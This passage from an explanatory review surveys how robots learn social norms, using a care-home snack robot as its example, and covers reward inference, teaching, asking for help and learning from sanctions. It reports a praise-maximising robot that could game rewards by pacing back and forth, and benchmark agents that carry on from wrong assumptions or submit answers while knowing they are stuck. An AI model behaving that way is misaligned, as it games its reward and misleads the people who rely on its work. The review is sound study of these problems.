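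R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ (phi) is a feature of the situation, such as whether somebody is blocking the screen, and each θ (theta) is a weight that the robot learns. But many sets of weights fit the same behaviour, such as when a carer walks behind the armchairs.

Context adds to the difficulty, since the television norm may apply only when the television is on. With the television on or off and each of eight residents awake or asleep, there are 512 contexts. Guo and colleagues learn one reward function for each norm and a separate function that estimates how much each norm matters in the current context, so they don't have to learn a reward for every combination. By their formula, a robot with one task and one norm would need less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing that it would need if it treated the context as part of the situation. In a simulation, their method worked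 for a robot waiter at a cocktail party, which had to serve guests who wanted something and keep clear of the rest. They assume that the robot's actions don't change the context, so the method would need adjusting if the robot could, for example, wake a resident.

Inverse reinforcement learning represents a norm as a penalty in a weighted sum. Constraint inference, which Scobee and Sastry described in 2019, instead represents it as a limit on which actions are allowed. The method assumes the demonstrator's goal is known and infers which actions must be forbidden to explain why she didn't choose a better route.

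Suppose three routes lead from the kitchen to the far chairs. Going in front of the television uses up time worth 1 point, going behind the armchairs 2 points, and going through the dining room 4 points. If people choose among the permitted routes in proportion to exp(−points), the probabilities are:

| Route | No limit | Front forbidden | Dining room forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the television | 0.71 | 0 | 0.73 |
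| Behind the armchairs | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Through the dining room | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0 |

The carer walks behind the armchairs. She is 3.4 times as likely to do so if walking in front is forbidden as if nothing is, so the robot raises its probability for the television norm from 0.3 to 0.59. After three such demonstrations, the probability reaches 0.94. Her route is only 1.04 times as likely if the dining room is forbidden, so the robot learns almost nothing about whether it is. In general, this likelihood ratio is 1 / (1 − p), where p is the share of choices that the norm would rule out.

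This method assumes that a demonstrator never breaks a real limit. One very inconvenient detour can therefore be almost conclusive, but a single careless crossing would convince the robot that there was no limit. The method can also add false limits, because assuming a ban on anything the carer hasn't done makes her behaviour at least slightly more likely. Once the robot has accepted that the front is forbidden, 20 demonstrations that avoid the dining room favour a ban on the dining room by about 13 to 1. But the carer may have avoided it only because it is slow, and the formula may overestimate how often people take slow routes. The robot therefore needs a rule for when to stop adding limits.

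A wrong guess about the goal does more damage. Suppose the carer also meant to collect empty cups from behind the armchairs, and a separate trip for them would have taken time worth 4 points. Going behind the armchairs was then her best route whether or not the norm existed. After three demonstrations, a robot that knew about the cups would raise the norm's probability from 0.3 to only 0.33, while one that thought she was only delivering tea would raise it to 0.94, as before. The second robot might then go the long way for months, even though the cups were enough to explain her route.

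### Why showing differs from doing

A carer doing her job takes the route that suits her, but when she is teaching the robot, she takes the route that makes the rule clear. For example, to show it that it may cross when the television is off, she says "watch me", switches the television off and walks straight across.

If the robot treats the demonstration as ordinary conduct, it learns only a little, because busy carers sometimes cross where they shouldn't. Suppose they cross 73% of the time when crossing is allowed and 27% of the time when it isn't. Seeing one crossing then raises the robot's probability that crossing is allowed with the television off from 0.5 to 0.73. But a teacher would hardly ever demonstrate a forbidden route. If she would do so 2% of the time, and would demonstrate an allowed one 90% of the time, her demonstration raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.98. The robot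 would need to see about four ordinary crossings to be as sure.

People also do things when teaching that they would not otherwise do. The carer might take a wide path along the wall to make the route obvious, or stand in front of the television and shake her head to show what not to do. A robot that took these for ordinary conduct might conclude that it must keep close to the wall, or that carers may stand in front of the television. It could also make the opposite mistake of treating ordinary conduct as a lesson, and look for a rule whenever a carer goes to check the radiator. The robot needs cues such as "watch me" to tell lessons from ordinary work. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, cites several studies in which people learned better from others who signalled that they were teaching.

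A robot shouldn't rely on people to teach perfectly. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) had untrained people teach a robot a concept and found that their teaching fell short of the best strategy in several ways. People could teach much faster with that strategy, but they found some parts of it more intuitive than others.

Demonstration does have an advantage when the teacher and the learner see different things. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), teachers watched a learner play a game and helped after each trial, either by chat or by demonstration. Some teachers could not see the shapes and colours on the learner's display. *Show or Tell?* concluded that demonstration is more robust to this mismatch. For example, a carer might tell a robot to go behind the green armchair, unaware that its sensors don't register colour. She could avoid the misunderstanding by walking the route herself.

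### What praise and blame mean

A robot can treat praise as a reward to collect or as a sign that it did the right thing. Ho and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dog called Fido, whose owner gives him a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. Fido learns to walk to the house if he takes the biscuits as a sign, but if he only wants biscuits, he learns to walk up and down the path forever, because each step back lets him earn another one. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. A teacher who expected learners to maximise reward would avoid such cycles or break them, for example by punishing the steps back.

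Three sets of experiments used this difference to find out how people teach. Participants judged individual actions by virtual dogs, trained a dog that the experimenters had programmed to improve, and taught learning algorithms of both types. They were strongly biased towards using rewards and punishments as signals. If residents do the same, a snack robot that tries to maximize praise may shuffle back and forth behind the armchairs instead of serving the tea.

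A robot that treats feedback as evidence can use it to update its beliefs about the rules. This weakens the claim by Baum and colleagues that reward can convey a norm only as something to weigh against other benefits. Their claim concerns feedback that directly shapes behaviour through training. A robot that takes "no" as evidence of what the residents forbid can record a limit instead of weighing the next "no" against the benefit of faster tea. However, its designers would have to build in that interpretation.

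A robot that hears only "no" still can't tell what it did wrong. Malle and colleagues describe three mistakes that a nurse-assistant robot could make, each of which needs a different correction. It may have misjudged the context ("No, we aren't in the patient room"), missed a norm, or given a norm the wrong strength. *Learning Rewards From Linguistic Feedback* presents a method that splits a teacher's comments into positive and negative opinions about features of the situation, then uses them to estimate what the teacher values. For example, "Nice and quiet, but you're in the way" would count in favour of the robot's volume and against its position, while a single score wouldn't separate the two.

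### How people choose between instructing and evaluating

Chi, Malle and their co-workers have studied which teaching method people prefer. In their experiments, instructing the robot means telling it which action to take now, not stating a general rule. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting, and could either instruct it or evaluate the action it proposed. Most participants (89.5%) used both methods, switching in response to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. Chi and Malle (2023) report in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* that people's growing trust in the robot also affects the choice. A robot that can learn from only one method would therefore miss part of what most people try to teach it.

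Teaching a robot also affects how much people trust it. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) randomly assigned participants to either teach a virtual robot or supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to making almost none. Teachers' trust held up better than supervisors' after the early mistakes, and teachers gained more trust in how the robot would do on other tasks. They also took more credit for its improvement. Some of that credit was probably undeserved, since the experimenters controlled the robot's performance, and people may come to trust a robot because they taught it, whether or not the teaching worked. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest that people will increasingly supervise robots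 and correct their mistakes instead of teaching them directly. If they are right, Chi and Malle's results are less encouraging.

### Learning from both at once

Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, designed an algorithm that accepts both methods. The robot keeps one estimate of the reward function and works out from it the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each situation s. It then adjusts the estimate so as to increase one of two quantities:

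- log π(a | s), if the teacher has named a as the right action
- f × log π(a | s), if the robot has taken action a and the teacher has given it the score f

A positive score makes the action more likely in future and a negative score makes it less likely.

In tests of the algorithm, simulated teachers taught a robot to reach a goal on a grid of 50 coloured cells while avoiding prohibited colours. When the teachers mixed instruction and evaluation, the robot usually reached the goal and committed very few violations. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal, but the exact proportions made only a modest difference. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation looked like the best compromise.

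How the teachers evaluated actions mattered more. One simulated teacher scored each action on its own merits and added a penalty for any immediate norm violation. Robots that planned ahead learned well from it. Another scored each action by where the robot's current behavior would lead in the long run. Robots trained by this second teacher either reached the goal but broke many norms, or broke few norms but rarely reached the goal. The algorithm treated every score as a rating of the latest action alone, although this teacher's scores also depended on what the robot was likely to do later.

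The level of detail in the teaching also matters. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues let teachers judge whole rooms instead of each step, and the robot learned faster and performed better. Similarly, a teacher could tell the snack robot that the space in front of the television is off limits, which is quicker than objecting to every metre of a bad route.

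*MAVRL*, a method presented in 2026, extends this approach to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, rankings and stops. It assumes that a single hidden reward function underlies them all, and uses a separate probability model for how each kind of feedback arises. Separate models are useful because each kind may have its own bias, as Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. For example, a nervous carer might press the stop button whenever the robot comes near her, yet rate it fairly afterwards.

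### What teachers think the robot has learned

People adjust their teaching to how well they think the learner is doing. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) reports that when a robot made errors, people spent longer teaching it and gave more detailed feedback on particular parts of its movements. Errors could also change which type of feedback they chose. So if the residents comment less in the robot's second week, they may think it has learned the rules, and their silence about a new route is weak evidence that they approve.

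People can also be wrong about when a robot learns. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, sort robots by how closely their learning follows the teaching. Some never update, some update once after the session, some at intervals during it, and some would update continuously. Dallas and colleagues then compare the robot's actual update schedule with the one its teacher would infer from its behaviour.

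Dallas and colleagues applied this scale to 20 papers. In several, the robot learned nothing from the interaction, but its gaze or prompt responses made it look as if it did. People wasted effort exaggerating their movements and adjusting their timing for its benefit. None of the 20 systems relied purely on continuous learning. Robots that updated only after the session tended to get repetitive demonstrations, because their teachers couldn't see what the robot still had to learn. Results improved when robots updated during the session or requested particular examples. The systems also differed in many other ways, so the timing of updates may not explain all of the improvement. Dallas and colleagues drew the papers from a single reference list and do not claim that their review is systematic.

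In the care home, the mismatch could mislead both the carer and the robot. Suppose a carer tells the robot at two o'clock to keep away from the television, and it nods but won't update until that night. At three it goes near the television again. She may decide that it ignores her and stop correcting it, or she may repeat the instruction all afternoon. If she repeats it five times, a robot that counts every correction as independent evidence will become far too sure of its interpretation, including any mistake about the scope of the rule. The robot would do better to repeat the rule back when she first states it, include the conditions it has assumed, and tell her that it can't follow the rule until tomorrow. She could then correct the conditions at once and keep the robot out of the common room for the afternoon.

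## Asking before acting

When carers teach the robot, they decide what it hears and when, whereas a robot that asks questions must decide whether to ask, what to ask, whom to ask and when. In the television example, a question with a half-point penalty is better than a trial crossing. But that calculation assumed that the answer is always right, that somebody is free to give it, and that the robot has noticed there is something to ask about.

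### What an answer is worth

A question is worth asking if the robot expects to gain more from the answer than it costs people to give it. The gain depends on how reliable the person is. As before, the robot has 20 deliveries ahead and thinks there is a 0.3 chance of a norm against crossing. Each crossing saves 1 point and each violation loses 10. Suppose it cannot read reactions and crosses only after hearing "yes, you may". If the person answers correctly with probability r, the answer is worth

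20 × [0.7 × r − 0.3 × 9 × (1 − r)]

The first product is the gain from a correct "yes", and the second is the loss from a wrong one. An answer from a carer who is right 90% of the time is worth 7.2 points instead of 14. An answer from a visitor who is right 80% of the time is worth only 0.4, which is less than the half point deducted for asking. The robot should therefore wait for a carer, even if a visitor is standing next to it. Wrong permissions account for most of the lost value, and a polite visitor who says "I'm sure it's fine" is likely to give one.

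Questions are more trouble to answer at some times than at others, so the robot should consider when to ask. Suppose it loses 3 points for asking during the news and 0.5 for asking during the adverts. Each delivery it makes without knowing the norm also loses it 0.7 points on average, compared with having a reliable answer. Waiting for the adverts saves 2.5 points on the question, so it is worthwhile if they are three deliveries away, which loses 2.1 points, but not if they are four away, which loses 2.8. It would be better still to ask before the residents sit down.

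### Choosing the question

If the robot asks "May I cross whenever the television is on?" instead of "May I cross now?", the answer could cover all twenty deliveries rather than just one. The broader question is more useful, but the carer may say yes without thinking of the exceptions.

The best question also depends on what the robot could do with each answer. Zhang, Durfee and Singh studied queries about safe side effects in 2018, and an invented example shows why these are tricky to choose. A robot could save 2 points by taking a route that requires moving a footstool, or 3 points by taking one that requires moving both the footstool and a rug. It thinks there is an even chance that each may be moved, and it leaves alone anything it has no permission to move. Asking about the footstool is worth 1 point. Asking only about the rug is worth nothing, because the robot can't use the second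 route without moving the footstool too. The robot should therefore ask about the footstool first. If it gets permission, asking about the rug becomes worth half a point, and it can decide whether that is enough to justify a second question. It should not ask about the vase on the windowsill, because none of its routes goes near the vase.

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, had a physical robot ask about norms. They drove Pepper, a humanoid robot, to ten places on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each one, Pepper filmed its surroundings and guessed what kind of place it was in, and the experimenter typed in the correct label. Pepper recognised four of the five places whose kind it had seen before, and correctly reported four of the other five as new. It then asked up to three randomly chosen yes/no questions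 about which of its six actions were permitted there: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching through its camera, and walking. Ayub and Wagner limited the questions to avoid annoying the person answering, but chose the number three arbitrarily. Three questions took about ten seconds.

Pepper became certain too easily. After one answer, it set the interval for a permission to 0–0 or 1–1, which leaves no room for doubt. It could ask at most six questions about each kind of place. The published table lists 24 permissions. Six have mixed answers, so they needed at least two answers each, which leaves only one for each of the other 18. Pepper still treated all 18 as settled. (The text and the table disagree about whether it asked about watching in the library.) An interval that started at 0–1 and narrowed with each answer would have shown how few answers Pepper had received.

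The experimenter based the answers on earlier research, not on the views of people who used those rooms, and Ayub and Wagner assumed that the answers were correct. Pepper did not act on what it had learned, a step they left to future work. The study therefore shows that a robot can collect permissions in real rooms, but not that its behaviour improves as a result.

Choosing questions by value would have changed what Pepper learned. By the table, it never asked whether it could walk in a library, a classroom or a kitchen, although it had to move through all of them. Suppose it is about to spend an afternoon in a library, where each violation loses 10 points. The other figures are also invented:

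| Action | Chance it is forbidden | Uncertainty (bits) | Planned uses | Points gained per use | Value of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0.2 | 0.72 | 20 | 1 | 16 |
| Walk | 0.05 | 0.29 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Listen | 0.1 | 0.47 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Talk quietly | 0.4 | 0.97 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Talk loudly | 0.95 | 0.29 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Be quiet | 0 | 0 | any | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how much better Pepper's best plan is with a reliable answer than without one. Three random questions are worth 15.6 points on average, while the three most valuable are worth 28. Asking about the three actions Pepper is least sure of would be worth only 23, because one of them is talking quietly, which it rarely needs to do. Walking is worth asking about even though it is probably fine, because Pepper would do it so often.

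Pepper would also not need a fixed limit of three questions. If each question carried a 5-point penalty, it should ask about watching and walking and then stop. It could ask fewer questions by inferring some answers from others, since a library that forbids quiet talk will not allow loud talk. It should also consider whether asking breaks a norm. Pepper asked its questions aloud, even in the libraries, before it knew whether it could talk there. Showing them on a screen would have been safer.

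### How unsure is unsure enough

These calculations need probabilities, and a robot's probabilities may be badly wrong. If it is 95% confident in its choices but right only 70% of the time, it will ask far too seldom. KnowNo, a system from 2023, addresses this problem with calibrated requests for help. A standard statistical method for calibration, called conformal prediction, would work like this for the snack robot:

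1. The designers collect 19 past situations in which a carer has marked the right route, and record the probability that the robot gave to that route each time.
2. They choose an acceptable error rate, here 10%. With 19 cases, this makes the cut-off the second-lowest of the recorded probabilities, say 0.25.
3. In a new situation, the robot keeps every route to which it gives a probability of at least 0.25.
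4. If exactly one route remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise it asks.

If the robot gives 0.6 to the route behind the armchairs, 0.3 to crossing in front and 0.1 to the dining room, two routes remain and it asks which to take. An overconfident robot will have given some right answers very low probabilities, so its cut-off will be lower, it will keep more routes and it will ask more often. If ε (epsilon) is the error rate, the guarantee is

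P(the right route is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

This holds only if the new situation comes from the same mix as the 19 old ones, so it no longer holds when the robot moves to another home. It is also an average over all situations, so a robot could be wrong at every bathroom door and still meet the 10% limit if bathroom doors make up less than a tenth of its decisions. Designers would need to calibrate separately for norms as serious as privacy.

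### What a mentor can guarantee

Plaut and colleagues use a formal model to study whether a robot can ask less and less over months of work without eventually causing a catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. At each step the robot sees a situation x and either chooses an action y or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) (mu) is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe. Crossing in front of the television hardly qualifies as a catastrophe, since the robot can apologise, but telling a visitor about a resident's diagnosis might.

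The robot's goal is to maximise the product of its payoffs over all T steps, because that product is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether:

μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

The robot's regret, R_T, is the mentor's product minus the robot's when both face the same situations. A robot with zero regret is as safe as its mentor.

The robot never observes the payoffs, which suits a care home where residents may hide their distress. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and relies on local generalization to carry them over to similar situations. If π(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, then for any similar situation x′,

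|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

The left-hand side is the change in safety from copying an earlier answer, and L limits how fast it can grow with distance.

Even with this assumption, their first result is negative. Take any algorithm whose share of steps spent asking shrinks towards zero. In the worst case, its expected regret approaches 1 as T grows:

lim (T → ∞) of the worst-case E[R_T] = 1

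The robot is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof uses a world with many kinds of situation, each with its own arbitrary right action, so an answer about one kind doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and the robot acts a million times but asks only 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 kinds, and if it guesses between two actions in those situations, it is wrong about 450,000 times. With L at 1, each mistake carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but the robot's chance of making all those mistakes without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

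The second result is positive. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic, there is an algorithm for which both of these hold:

E[R_T] → 0 and E[number of questions] / T → 0

The total extra risk disappears, not just the average risk per step, and the robot becomes almost self-sufficient. "Learnable" has two versions here. The first requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent could force on the best possible learner if the learner heard the right answer after every guess. The second requires a finite VC dimension, a looser measure of how many patterns of right answers the class can produce, and also requires that the situations not be too concentrated on a few cases.

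The algorithm works in four steps:

1. It gives a weight to each candidate policy the mentor might be following.
2. From time to time, at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.
3. Otherwise it picks a policy in proportion to the weights and looks at the action that the policy recommends.
4. It searches its stored answers for a similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If it finds one close enough, it acts. If not, it asks.

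Step 4 keeps mistakes from doing serious harm, and the weights keep them rare. The algorithm asks when the situation is unfamiliar, whereas Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent hands over to a mentor when every plan has a bad worst case. The algorithm also doesn't need to model the whole world.

In this model, the robot and the mentor always face the same situations, even after the robot has behaved badly. Suppose the robot offends a resident, who bars it from her room. It would then be compared with a mentor who is also outside the door, so losing access wouldn't count against it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, correct this by letting actions have permanent consequences. They start the robot and the mentor in the same place, let each act independently, and compare their total rewards, so each day the robot is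 barred from a room where the mentor would have been welcome counts against it.

They prove that, under similar assumptions, the robot can still earn nearly as much reward per step as the mentor while the share of steps spent asking goes to zero. The limits on both total regret and the number of questions grow in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of features that describe a situation, and smaller factors are left out. Dividing by T gives the rate per step, which falls very slowly when n is large. With ten features, halving the rate that the proof allows takes about four million times as many steps. The robot may do better in practice, but the proof does not promise that it will stop bothering people within the lifetime of a care home. Plaut and colleagues say themselves that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded data could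 greatly reduce the number of questions.

### Whether norms fit the assumptions

Norms fit the learnability condition well as long as they really are rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner considered 68 candidate norms, which can form 2⁶⁸ sets. If the set in force determines what the mentor does, and the mentor chooses between two actions, the Littlestone dimension is at most 68. A learner that rules out at least half of the remaining sets with every mistake makes at most 68 mistakes. The impossibility result applies when norms lack this structure, for instance if each resident had a separate, arbitrary rule for every hour of every day.

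Local generalization is a greater problem, because a small difference can reverse what a norm allows. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case in medicine, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that treated size as a smooth scale would violate local generalization, but a better description would place the two spots far apart. Their algorithm needs only a reliable measure of how far each new situation is from earlier ones, not the description itself.

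That is still a demanding requirement for the snack robot. Suppose it compares camera images, and the television takes up 1% of the picture. The common room looks almost the same whether the television is on or off, so the robot matches it to a familiar situation in which the carer crossed, and crosses without any sign that it should have asked. If the designers make the distance measure sensitive to every small change, a moved cushion will make the room unfamiliar and the robot will keep asking. They still have to choose which features matter most.

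The mentor in the model is also simpler than a real carer. Her policy is fixed, she is always available, and asking her never breaks a norm. In a care home, several people may give conflicting answers. The robot's regret is measured against the mentor's behaviour, so if she is careless, a robot with no regret will be just as careless. She must also show what the robot should do, which may differ from what she would do herself. A nurse may walk into a resident's bedroom at night to check on them, but a snack robot that copied the nurse would be intruding.

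### Agents that do not notice the gap

To ask for help, a robot must recognise that it lacks something. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this in AI agents that write software and query databases. They took 300 tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. Of the gaps, 42% were missing facts, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, a language model that supplied a missing fact if the agent asked about it and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

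With full information, four leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask for missing information, they solved 4–24%, so most of the drop came from not getting that information. Among later models, GPT-5.5 solved 29% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27% when they had to make the same decision, and newer models may do better.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 seldom asked questions and carried on confidently from wrong assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of them were on target. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

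Many gaps became apparent only after work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A care-home robot that asked all its questions at the start of a shift would similarly miss those that arise only during the work, such as what to do about a footstool in its way.

Trinh and colleagues score questions with a measure they call Ask-F1:

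Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that address a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only about 14.5%, so it can't do well by asking about everything. But the measure counts all gaps equally, so a robot that asked about the cushions but not the bathroom would score the same as one that did the opposite. A score for norms should weight each gap by the harm of getting it wrong.

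Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask questions by giving it 0.3 points for each one that identified a gap, deducting 0.1 for each one that didn't, and adding a final reward for the share of gaps found. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, which suggests that part of the skill is general.

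The benchmark tests missing task information, not norms, which may be harder. An agent that guesses a missing fact usually produces a wrong result, but a robot that breaks a norm may still deliver the tea, so the task itself gives no sign that anything is missing. The models in *NormAct* often overlooked even familiar norms, so they might not ask about unfamiliar ones. The benchmark's simulated person also always knows the answer, and answering takes them no time or effort.

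### What a question does to the listener

A robot that asks real people too many questions may annoy them and get less accurate answers. The tenth interruption of an afternoon is probably more annoying than the first, and an annoyed carer may say "yes, fine" without thinking. If that lowers her accuracy from 90% to 80%, the value of her answer about the television drops from 7.2 points to 0.4.

A robot's question can also change what people think is acceptable. Many robots are built to ask for clarification of an ambiguous command before they check whether they would carry it out. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, suspected that asking suggests the robot is willing to obey. If somebody tells a robot to punch Sean and it asks which Sean, it seems prepared to punch one of them, even if it would later refuse.

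They tested the idea with 58 online participants, who first watched a video of a Pepper robot in a laboratory where a computer was running an experiment. The participants rated, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer and how permissible they thought the robot would find it. They gave the act itself an average rating of about 2. Half then saw a person ask the robot to "inspect the computer", and the other half saw the person ask it to "knock over the computer". In both videos the robot asked whether the person meant the computer on the left or the one on the right. Everyone then rated the same act again.

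Ratings rose more in the group that saw the "knock over" video, by about one standard deviation on both questions. For the participants' own views, the data were about 310 times as probable if the groups differed as if they did not. For the views they attributed to the robot, the ratio was about 331. Earlier studies, in which people only read such conversations, had similar results.

However, the two groups heard different requests as well as different questions. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the human's request or the repeated mention of knocking over a computer could have caused the change. Some participants may also have inferred that the computers did not matter after all.

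A later experiment answers part of this objection. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, showed 80 people a video in which an office worker asks a Pepper robot to steal the cash box. In one version, the robot asks whether he means the green one or the red one. In the other, it says it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible. The data were 18.7 times as probable under a model in which the refusal lowered these ratings as under one in which it had no effect. These viewers were also much more likely to think the robot disapproved, and they rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate. The request was the same in both videos, so it can't explain the difference on its own.

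But nobody in that experiment saw the request without a reply, so it is unclear how much the question weakened the norm and how much the refusal strengthened it. Both experiments measured ratings straight after short videos, so they do not show how long the effect lasts or whether it changes what people do.

The refusal came from an algorithm that Jackson and Williams designed to check a command before asking about it. The robot lists every plausible interpretation and simulates each one, looking for anything forbidden or impossible. What it does next depends on how many acceptable interpretations are left:

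- If none is left, it explains why it can't do any of them.
- If there is one, it says that it assumes this is what the person meant, and does it.
- If there are several, it asks the person to choose among those only.

For example, when somebody says "get the vase" and the robot isn't allowed to handle the fragile one, it announces that it will fetch the plastic one. Asking for confirmation first would be safer where a wrong guess does serious damage, but Jackson and Williams wanted to spare well-meaning people the extra question. They are less confident in assuming that the person meant something permitted when a command has dozens of forbidden interpretations and only one allowed. A very vague command could also have too many interpretations for the robot to simulate.

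They had earlier proposed testing other replies, including questions that draw attention to the norm ("Do you really want me to knock over a computer?"), plain refusals and rebukes. The tone would have to match the seriousness of the offence, because people like a robot less if it reacts too harshly to a minor one.

The algorithm works only if the robot already knows what is forbidden, which is a further difficulty for a robot that is still learning norms. It can remove any option that is probably forbidden before asking, but it needs to ask about the doubtful ones. The question "Should I cross in front of the television on my way there or on my way back?" presupposes that crossing is allowed, as does the calibrated robot's offer of crossing as one of two routes. Before asking about details, the robot should ask "Is it all right to cross while people are watching?", which leaves the answer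 open. Neither experiment tested a question of this kind, so it might still suggest to some listeners that the norm is negotiable. That risk seems small for crossing in front of the television, but designers should build in the prohibition on opening residents' letters from the start, so that the robot never has to ask about it.

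## Trying an action and learning from the reaction

Trying means acting while unsure of a norm and using people's reactions as evidence about it. For example, if nobody is free to answer a robot's question, or the robot doubts the answer, it can still cross in front of the television and see how the residents react.

A robot that tries crossing in front of the residents first estimates how likely it is that there is a norm against this. It watches them as it crosses, and goes round next time if they object. A careless robot could make the same movement, but it either has not considered the norm or does not notice the response, so the residents lose their view and the robot learns nothing.

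Trying an action also differs from a breaching experiment, a method associated with the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which a researcher deliberately breaks an everyday norm to reveal expectations that people usually take for granted. The researcher is fairly sure the norm exists and wants the disruption. The robot does not know whether there is a norm and would rather find that there is none, so it should choose the mildest action that would still draw a reaction if the norm exists.

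### Acting on a random draw of norms

An agent can use sampling as a simple way to decide when to try an action. It obeys a randomly drawn set of norms for a while, then draws a new set. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's work, agents include each candidate norm in a draw with the probability they currently give it. Until the next draw, they act as if the included norms were certain and the others did not exist, but they keep watching one another and updating their probabilities. As evidence builds up, the draws become more alike, so the agents gradually stop experimenting.

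The method doesn't account for how bad a violation would be, so the snack robot would cross just as often if the penalty were 1,000 points instead of 10. Designers could include every serious norm in every draw until there is good evidence against it. An objection should also trigger a new draw at once, because a robot that drew once an afternoon and ignored objections until the next day could commit 20 violations in a row.

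In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiment with three newcomers and no initial norms or sanctions, each agent drew norms to try 20 times, once every 15 steps. Even if their beliefs had never changed, there would have been a 95% chance that at least one agent would try any given norm. When an agent happened to comply with a norm, the others became more confident in it and drew it more often. Belief in some norms rose gradually, and then all three agents agreed on them quite suddenly.

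Based on the frequencies that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report, agents in eight of the 13 runs adopted a duty for one role to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. In six runs, they adopted the useless ban on moving while facing east, and in four they kept off one another's land. The agents' trials created these norms, since none existed beforehand.

Sampling was much worse at preserving obligations. The community forgot its obligations over three generations even when every agent lived for 600 steps, twice as long as a learner had needed to pick up most norms from agents that practised them steadily. A newcomer could learn the duties of its role from only one elder, and that elder kept sampling new sets of norms, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suspect was part of the problem. An agent that gives an obligation a probability of 0.8 and samples three more times before it can finish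 will fulfil the obligation only 51% of the time.

A care-home robot with the same fault might set off to answer a call button and turn back halfway. It should finish any obligation it has started before it draws again. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not test this fix.

### Learning from sanctions without a list of rules

Sampling requires a list of candidate norms. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) presents agents that have no such list and learn from experience what the group punishes.

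In one of the two simulated games, the agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries of each colour grow faster the more of the field that colour covers, so everyone eats more if they all plant the same colour. But half of the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and they would all rather eat than plant. An agent can zap a neighbour to freeze it for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removes the neighbour for 25 steps and takes away 10 of its points.

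Each agent trains a neural network to predict whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The network learns from every occasion when any agent could have zapped another, and not zapping counts as approval. At the same time, the agent learns by trial and error how to earn more reward. That reward includes a small bonus for zapping when the network predicts that the group would zap, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it predicts that the group would not.

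The training adjusts the network so as to reduce the average of

−z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log (1 − Ψ(c))

where c is what the potential punisher saw, Ψ(c) (psi) is the predicted probability of punishment, and z is 1 if the agent zapped and 0 if it didn't.

Over 20 runs, groups with this network concentrated more on a single colour and earned more than groups without it. Some of them settled on blue, which nobody preferred, because the network had reinforced whatever the agents happened to plant and punish early on. So an agent that learns from sanctions learns which behaviour its group punishes, but avoiding that behaviour may not benefit the group.

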